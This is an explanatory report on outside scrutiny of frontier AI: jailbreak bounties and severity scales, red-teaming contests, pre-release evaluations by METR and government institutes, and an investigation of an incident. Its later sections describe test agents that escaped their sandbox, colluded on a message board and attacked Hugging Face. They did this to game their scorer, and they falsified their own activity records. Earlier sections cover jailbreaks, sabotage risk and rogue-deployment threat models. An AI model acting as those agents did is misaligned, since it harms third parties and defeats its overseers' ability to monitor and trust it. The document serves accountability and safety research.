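Software companies can rate flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI developers had no equivalent in June 2026, when one report led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic maintained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was minor because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks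 the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, takes less effort to use or is easier for an attacker to learn of. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other criteria. The Amazon finding would therefore rate very low, if one accepts Anthropic's tests of the other models.

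Under the rule about how easily attackers could learn of a jailbreak, one that is already public gets full points, while one that a trusted finder keeps confidential can get none. This is sensible as a measure of danger, but it has the odd effect that publishing a jailbreak raises its official severity and keeping it secret makes the developer's record look better.

### OpenAI's contest on Kaggle

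On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The same day, OpenAI opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, offering $500,000 in prizes for red-teaming the smaller model.

Contestants had three weeks to submit up to five distinct problems, each with a report detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it. OpenAI was more interested in misbehaviour by the model itself than in forbidden answers. Examples included deception, sabotage, hidden goals and reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. The judges scored entries on how severe and broad the harm was, how new the finding was and whether others could reproduce it. Contestants also got credit for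 sharing their tools and notebooks. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2025), the judges came from several laboratories and included OpenAI staff.

The contest drew more than 5,900 participants, but the final count was just over 600 teams, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). If each team had used its full allowance, the judges would have had about 3,000 findings to check in the 16 days set aside for judging. They chose ten winners, including the AI governance company Holistic AI, which received $50,000. Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing workshop. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the blogger ndurner, one of the presenters, highlighted a project whose finding about the open-weight gpt-oss also applied to o4-mini, a model whose weights OpenAI has not released.

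In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, Jen Weedon (2025) welcomed the contest but questioned its emphasis on novelty. A contestant had little reason to document a known problem that OpenAI had failed to fix, such as misinformation or weaker performance in some languages. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain how it would decide which findings to act on. That question is especially hard to answer for an open-weight model like gpt-oss, because OpenAI could turn a finding into a test for future models but could not repair copies that people had already downloaded.

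### DEF CON and the ARIA pilot

In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, took turns attacking language models from eight companies. A later contest there focused on one openly available model, OLMo, and a panel assessed written reports of its flaws. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes that contest from a contestant's perspective.

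In late 2024, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the 2023 event, worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the pilot of a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online stage in September and October, and 457 people enrolled.

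Participants attacked three language models in three everyday settings: they tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors or propose nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to give away plots. These harms are minor compared with those of a biological weapon, but people can recognise them without specialist training or a security clearance.

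The second stage took place in person at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, from 24 to 26 October. The organisers drew the red team from the 30 highest scorers online and split it into two groups. Four companies had applied to have their products tested. The red-teamers tried to provoke failures in six risk categories from a NIST list. They also judged whether the list was useful for red-teaming, although sponsors rarely ask testers to criticise the sponsor's own definitions.

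Kennedy and colleagues say much more about how the exercise worked than about what it found. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in August 2025 that the teams at the conference had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and shortcomings in NIST's framework, but that NIST had not published a report on the exercise. A government sponsor can therefore leave the public as uninformed as a company can. A related exercise with Singapore's media and technology regulator covered nine countries and languages and had a clearer result. According to Kennedy and colleagues, it supplied data for new tests and identified problems that the Singapore government is now working on. Several of the paper's authors work for Humane Intelligence, which has an interest in governments commissioning more of these events.

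### What openness adds

Opening testing to the public produces more attempts. The security company Gray Swan (2025) held a month-long public contest with the British government's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave while acting as agents. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, or less than $3 per success. An invited panel could not have made as many attempts for that money.

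Those people were still looking for the 44 behaviours the organisers had specified. The wording of such a request also affects the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and then ran an experiment. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human testers, rewrote them for different harms and levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that included examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined the harm were associated with fewer. Naming the harm very broadly or very precisely was associated with more successful attacks than naming it at a level in between. Human contestants may respond differently from an AI attacker, but the experiment is a good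 reason to distrust any count of flaws reported without the instructions. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to publish them.

The developer can also decide afterwards that a finding falls outside the definition. Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, someone known for jailbreaking AI models announced that they had jailbroken it. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a true jailbreak because it had not got past the separate classifiers. Anthropic may well have been right, but there was no neutral party to decide.

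A bounty with a different sponsor would avoid some of this. 0DIN pays for flaws in many developers' models, and its *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* claims that 0DIN already had eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 when the Amazon finding became news. 0DIN has its own incentive to make the list long, because its business depends on there being jailbreaks to find, but it can keep a record that no single developer controls.

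Public involvement also tends to come late. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They found that the events let the public judge only systems companies had already built, and gave people no direct say in systems still in development. Prompting a finished product is a poor way to learn, for example, whether the company rushed its release. Singh and colleagues saw some value in the events as public education, but they wanted red-teamers to examine the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it, as military and security red teams often do.

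The private bounties do a little better on timing. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's invited participants tested safeguards before the company released them, while Kaggle's thousands of entrants tested a model that was already public. Participants who accept vetting and secrecy can start early enough for their findings to change the product, but they still can't question whether the company should build it.

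### Secrecy and legal protection

Participants in Anthropic's model safety bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without the company's consent, they may not describe jailbreaks they have found, even after Anthropic has fixed them, or reveal the test questions or details of the safeguards. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

Critics of similar terms in software bounties say that companies use them to buy silence. In 2019 the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh discovered that a website could switch on the camera of a Mac user who had installed Zoom, the video-calling program. He turned down a bounty because its terms would have stopped him from publishing his findings even after a fix. He gave the company 90 days, a common deadline in software security, and then published. Zoom and Apple removed the component responsible within days.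 A researcher who has signed a permanent non-disclosure agreement can't set such a deadline, so the company can take as long as it likes to fix the flaw.

A bounty can give hunters legal protection as well as money. Breaking into a computer system without authorisation is a crime in many countries, but a company that invites people to try has authorised them, at least within the rules it sets. AI researchers more often risk losing their accounts. Someone who spends weeks asking a chatbot about pathogens, for example, will probably violate its terms of use. Anthropic reduces much of that risk by giving participants a free version of its latest model for "authorized red-teaming activities". But its published summary of the terms contains no express promise not to sue, and the authorisation would be of little help to someone studying a harm outside the bounty's scope.

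A company could offer the same protection without requiring silence, by authorising research and letting people publish after a fixed period. OpenAI came close to this with the Kaggle contest, where it rewarded entrants for sharing their work. Secrecy is easier to justify when a model is closed and the jailbreak still works, because publishing the jailbreak would give attackers a usable tool. That justification weakens once the developer has fixed the problem. A developer that hosts its own model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas software users may take months to install an update. The same technique could still work on another company's model, and the Kaggle finding that carried over to o4-mini suggests that this can happen. That risk would justify a delay long enough for other developers to check their own models, but not a permanent ban on describing flaws that no longer exist.

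## Testing before release by METR and government institutes

Bounty hunters and invited red-teamers mostly look for ways to make a model misbehave. Specialist evaluators such as METR also measure what a model can do. A red-teamer may spend ten hours with a model, while an evaluator may bring tests that took thousands of hours to build. The evaluator needs the developer's agreement to run those tests before release.

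### From GPT-4 to o3

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the team test several early versions for signs that the model could seek power or act on its own. The team could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer prompts and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that a reliable judgement would require the evaluators to experiment on the final version and do their own fine-tuning.

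Anthropic gave the METR team early access to Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and said working with them had taken a lot of scientific and engineering support. After that, METR seems to have had no special access to anyone's unreleased models for about a year, and other specialist evaluators had little more. Google DeepMind was a partial exception. It shared a model with the British government's new institute, and gave other outside groups some weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro whose safety filters they could switch off.

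Some people in the field believed that METR was auditing the developers. METR corrected them in 2024, saying it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and that its work had been informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. Its main aim was to develop tests that others, including governments, could use.

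Access became more common in 2025, but it was often brief. In February METR reported that it had received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release. After testing OpenAI's o3, it again complained of having little time. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and expected that more effort would have raised the model's scores. METR added that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks.

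OpenAI described the terms for o3 in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks. Evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers, though OpenAI still capped the number. They received early checkpoints and candidates for the final version, and OpenAI gave some of them a helpful-only model. This was much better access than METR had to GPT-4, but OpenAI kept most of its control over the results. As in OpenAI's contracts, evaluators needed its approval to publish anything about the period before release, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system card.

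### Why time matters

If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 runs, the chance that an evaluator sees it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9999^*n*. That chance is about 39% for 5,000 runs and 99.3% for 50,000, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000 runs. If the developer caps the evaluator at 1,000 runs a day, 5,000 runs take five days and 50,000 take fifty.

Developers do see rates this low. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes replaying parts of OpenAI staff's recent coding work with the new model. About 0.01% of the results, or one in 10,000, showed misbehaviour at the second-highest level of severity. A company whose staff use a model all day will eventually see such cases, but an evaluator who has a week to test it may well not.

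The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the evaluator recognises the behaviour when it appears. A higher cap can make up for fewer days when each run is short, but long tasks are expensive to repeat. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model succeeded once, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Ten attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

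Short tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at the network attack, and performance was still improving near that limit. A low score on a short test may therefore reflect the token budget more than the model's ability.

### Reviewing Anthropic's case

Even with unlimited time, an evaluator couldn't assess a model's risk by testing alone, because the risk also depends on how the company uses the model and whether its staff would notice if something went wrong. Someone has to combine all this into an argument. METR can review a developer's risk report, looking for mistakes in the developer's argument, or it can build an independent case by deciding which dangers to consider, gathering its own evidence and reaching its own conclusion. Reviewing is quicker, but METR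 may overlook a danger that the developer left out. Building an independent case makes this less likely but requires the developer to share much more.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage anything in a way that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic had considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It based its argument on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic had already released both models, so METR could not delay their release.

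The review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted draft, an internal critique of the draft and samples of data from earlier tests. METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. One concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

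METR would have struggled to discover this by testing the model, and a reviewer who accepted the first answer would have missed it. But the correction still came from Anthropic. METR tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but completed only one interview before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

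METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It listed three significant disagreements, down from six in an earlier draft. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals by something like instinct, without spelling them out in its chain of thought. Opus 4 might also recognise a test without mentioning it. METR still considered serious trouble unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that will apply less to stronger models.

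Anthropic also asked METR to assess its redactions publicly. METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, so it could confirm that the published report marked every redaction. The redacted details concerned training methods, data filtering, differences between models and the status of internal research, and METR accepted that they were commercially sensitive or open to misuse. For the redactions that mattered most to METR's judgement, Anthropic followed METR's suggestion and told readers what kind of information it had removed. A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. METR reviewed two more Anthropic risk assessments in the spring of 2026.

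### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began its own assessment of AI risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the companies' use of AI over one month rather than a particular product. An AI agent can do damage inside a company months before its public release, so a test timed to the release would come too late to prevent that damage.

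METR asked whether these internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if their progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish it or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The best models still needed to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, which made them easier to monitor. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have also tested the systems that developers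 use to monitor their own agents.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

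Unlike in some of METR's earlier work, the companies had no right to approve the final report. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then remove or anonymise anything non-public about itself before METR published. METR noted a cut only if it thought the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says that some interesting supporting detail was cut without a note. Readers of the Anthropic review, by contrast, could at least see where each cut was.

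A company could also withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether any others started and then withdrew. A developer with embarrassing information would have had a good reason to withdraw.

METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It didn't often contest redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant to the main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though customers and lawmakers might have found those most useful. METR still stands by its conclusions. It is funded by donations, so it avoids the usual conflict of interest of an auditor paid by its client. But it accepts free use of developers' models, and it can't do this kind of work unless developers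 give it access.

METR still tests individual models. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026, and later investigated an incident at OpenAI.

### How governments get access

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023. The British one later became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. They have technical staff, public money and, unlike METR, access to classified information. But they too test unreleased models by agreement with the developer.

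The American institute made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI later renegotiated its agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI still had no permanent basis in law, so a future administration could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress.

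NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Staff from other agencies can take part, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. For GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI gave CAISI one checkpoint close to the launch version and another that refused fewer hacking requests. CAISI's experts switched to the second when the first refused.

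This kind of testing is itself risky. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations. Developers who worry about handing over a model without its safeguards now have a stronger argument, but somebody has to test what these models can do, so the sensible response is to improve the evaluators' security.

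### The joint exercises

Governments also test models together. The institutes' international network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, mainly to improve testing methods. Adan and colleagues used these exercises to distinguish taking part from having control.

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the February 2025 exercise on languages, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for annotators. Kenya's institute annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. Canada did the translation, annotation and analysis for Cantonese and Farsi.

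Singapore and Britain led the July exercise, which covered AI agents. Australia ran its own tests, as it had in February, and France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office also ran tests or variations on them. Four institutes besides the two leaders contributed substantially to the design, and of these only Kenya's ran no models.

When institutes divide the work, the people best placed to notice a mistake may not control the tool that makes it, though the division can be efficient and an institute may prefer to do the part it knows best. In the July exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this caused the errors. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work, which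 would let it check the scores in its own language.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In April 2026, AISI tested whether GPT-5.5's safeguards would stop it from helping hackers. The safeguards mattered because AISI had just judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on short hacking tasks, though the lead was within the margin of error. After six hours of work, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that made the model give forbidden answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

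OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards and gave AISI a new version to check. That version had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April anyway. It reported that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its own campaigns with outside red-teamers, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had found the safeguards sufficient.

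In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked. Hashim did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and accepted that the new safeguards might hold and that OpenAI's monitoring of accounts gave some extra protection. Hashim objected that OpenAI had decided alone to release the model after a capable outside evaluator had found a serious flaw and been unable to check the repair, and thought no frontier developer should have that power.

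The episode is good evidence that government testing can improve a product before release, since AISI found a flaw in six hours and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. It is also good evidence for Hashim's complaint, because checking that known attacks are blocked is a weaker test than letting the people who found the last one try again. OpenAI could have corrected the configuration and waited for the result, but it had no obligation to. Publishing the facts in its system card was enough to embarrass the company but not to stop the release.

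### Who decides on release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered. The government then asks participating developers for access to these models for up to 30 days before they release them to their first "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the classified standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models first.

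Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed that it had begun with a limited preview at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners got the model while CAISI evaluated it, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

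The restrictions ended in early July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted them, but a White House official replied that the government had given no permission because none was needed, and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The executive order does bar mandatory licensing, but the request had come only weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's two models, so OpenAI had reason to take it seriously.

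A government can hold up a release without taking responsibility for approving one. This gives its evaluators more influence than METR has, but it gives the public no way to check how they use that influence. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September.

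## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to help explain harm that OpenAI's models had already caused. METR and the government institutes mostly test models for potential harm.

OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, with some safeguards switched off. It ran tens of thousands of copies as agents, in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and made it public on 21 July.

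### The proposal and the agreement

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a post METR published on 28 July about how to investigate incidents like this one. METR wanted developers to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents, and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst cases or at least review them in depth. It said investigators should first establish what happened: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR expected this to take weeks or months, but thought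 a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

The next day OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's proposal.

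| What METR's post asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only. OpenAI had deactivated the research prototype and said its own researchers could not use it either |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 agent transcripts, most of which arrived on the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
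| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six resembled questions in METR's post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach went and how OpenAI had responded. The date range also excluded unauthorised communication between agents in May and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that this later compromise probably matters more than the Hugging Face attack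 for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem.

The limits also kept the investigators from examining OpenAI's own decisions. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports, from the company's account, that an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents' improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An accident investigator would normally want to know what those people understood at the time and who else they told, but this was outside the METR team's brief.

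As usual, METR took no fee but accepted free use of the model from its developer, OpenAI. The team estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits. The pace of the work depended on OpenAI, which raised the team's usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

### Three visits

OpenAI first invited the team for two days. The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and had to ask staff to retrieve data for them. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and got about 200 more during the visit. Late on the final day they received the full contents of the agents' main message board, 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the records were. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for fuller records, but said they could also proceed without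 them if the report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without them, since assembling the records would take too long.

On their second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the attack their transcripts covered. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. A sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even at 48% they would have been missing most of the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts found by a simple search. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their records.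 Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

The team learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, which at least 96 of the transcripts show. An earlier search for deception had missed this, and a report based on the original two days would have left it out. OpenAI deserves credit for letting the investigators back in twice, which it had no obligation to do.

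### Using AI to investigate AI

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search the records for particular kinds of behaviour and write up the results. This was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to rely on much of it without checking it.

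The investigators caught some mistakes in the AI analysts' work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Greenblatt semi-seriously called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

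The investigators never noticed the model lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have. They also say that they could not have done the work in the available time without the model. That is surely true, but OpenAI chose how much time they had. With a few more weeks, they could have read more of the important transcripts themselves and checked more of the model's conclusions.

### What the agents were after

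OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, suggested that a model had broken into Hugging Face to find an answer key, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how they were scored, so that they could cheat without being caught. The hacking test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

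The evidence for this comes from the agents' chains of thought. The team used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the AI chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete, though the agents' reasoning gave it some support.

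About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the others. A few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

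The most reassuring finding is that the agents falsified their records to fool the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. This finding is also among those that depend most on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators relied on to recognise deception. They say their searches could have missed stronger examples, especially if there were only a few.

### What OpenAI removed or changed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not already public. Their private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited them to 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. Citing intellectual property, it also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research prototype, some figures, and technical details of its computing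 environment. The report marks many of these cuts where they occur, and a statement on the first page says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

As well as being redacted, the report went through four rounds of feedback from OpenAI between 2 and 24 August. The investigators say, and Reuters reported in October, that they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. The drafts aren't public, so readers can't tell whether any finding became less prominent. The investigators also say they worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

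There is no sign that OpenAI made the outside investigators say anything false. Still, a team that hopes to be invited back has a reason to choose the milder of two accurate sentences, and readers couldn't tell from a redaction notice that it had done so.

The arrangement was also one-sided. OpenAI read the investigators' drafts and drew on their work for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report until both came out on 26 August. Checking OpenAI's claims was outside their scope.

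### Why testing before release would have missed it

The research prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI never intended to release it, so a rule requiring outsiders to test every model before release would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol did have outside testing before release, including an evaluation by METR in June. But OpenAI says the safeguards around its public products, which were off during the internal tests, would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Evaluators could therefore have found the finished product safe while OpenAI was using the same model dangerously internally.

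The number of agents also mattered. They shared discoveries over several days, and the investigators believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent could not have managed alone. An evaluator who tests one copy of a model at a time would probably not see this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had come much closer to anticipating the problem, warning that small rogue deployments inside the companies were plausible.

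### Damaging findings on the developer's terms

OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, agreed to the questions, held the records and could cut the text. The resulting report still embarrassed the company. thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found it far more revealing than OpenAI's own report, which had mostly confirmed what people already knew. Senator Josh Hawley cited the investigators' report in September when he opened a Senate inquiry, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). One of his 16 questions to OpenAI was why it had continued testing after seeing signs of trouble, a question METR's team had not been free to investigate. Representative Greg Casar criticized the arrangement, writing to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not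 public release".

The investigators' skill and persistence explain part of the result, particularly their insistence on measuring what was missing from the records. OpenAI also had little to gain from suppressing the report. Hugging Face had already published an account based on its own logs, and OpenAI had publicly announced that METR would be involved, so people would have noticed if no report had appeared. A developer is under much less pressure when nobody else knows about an incident. The case is therefore good evidence that invited outsiders can publish bad news about a failure that is already public, but only weak evidence of what would happen if the developer alone knew.

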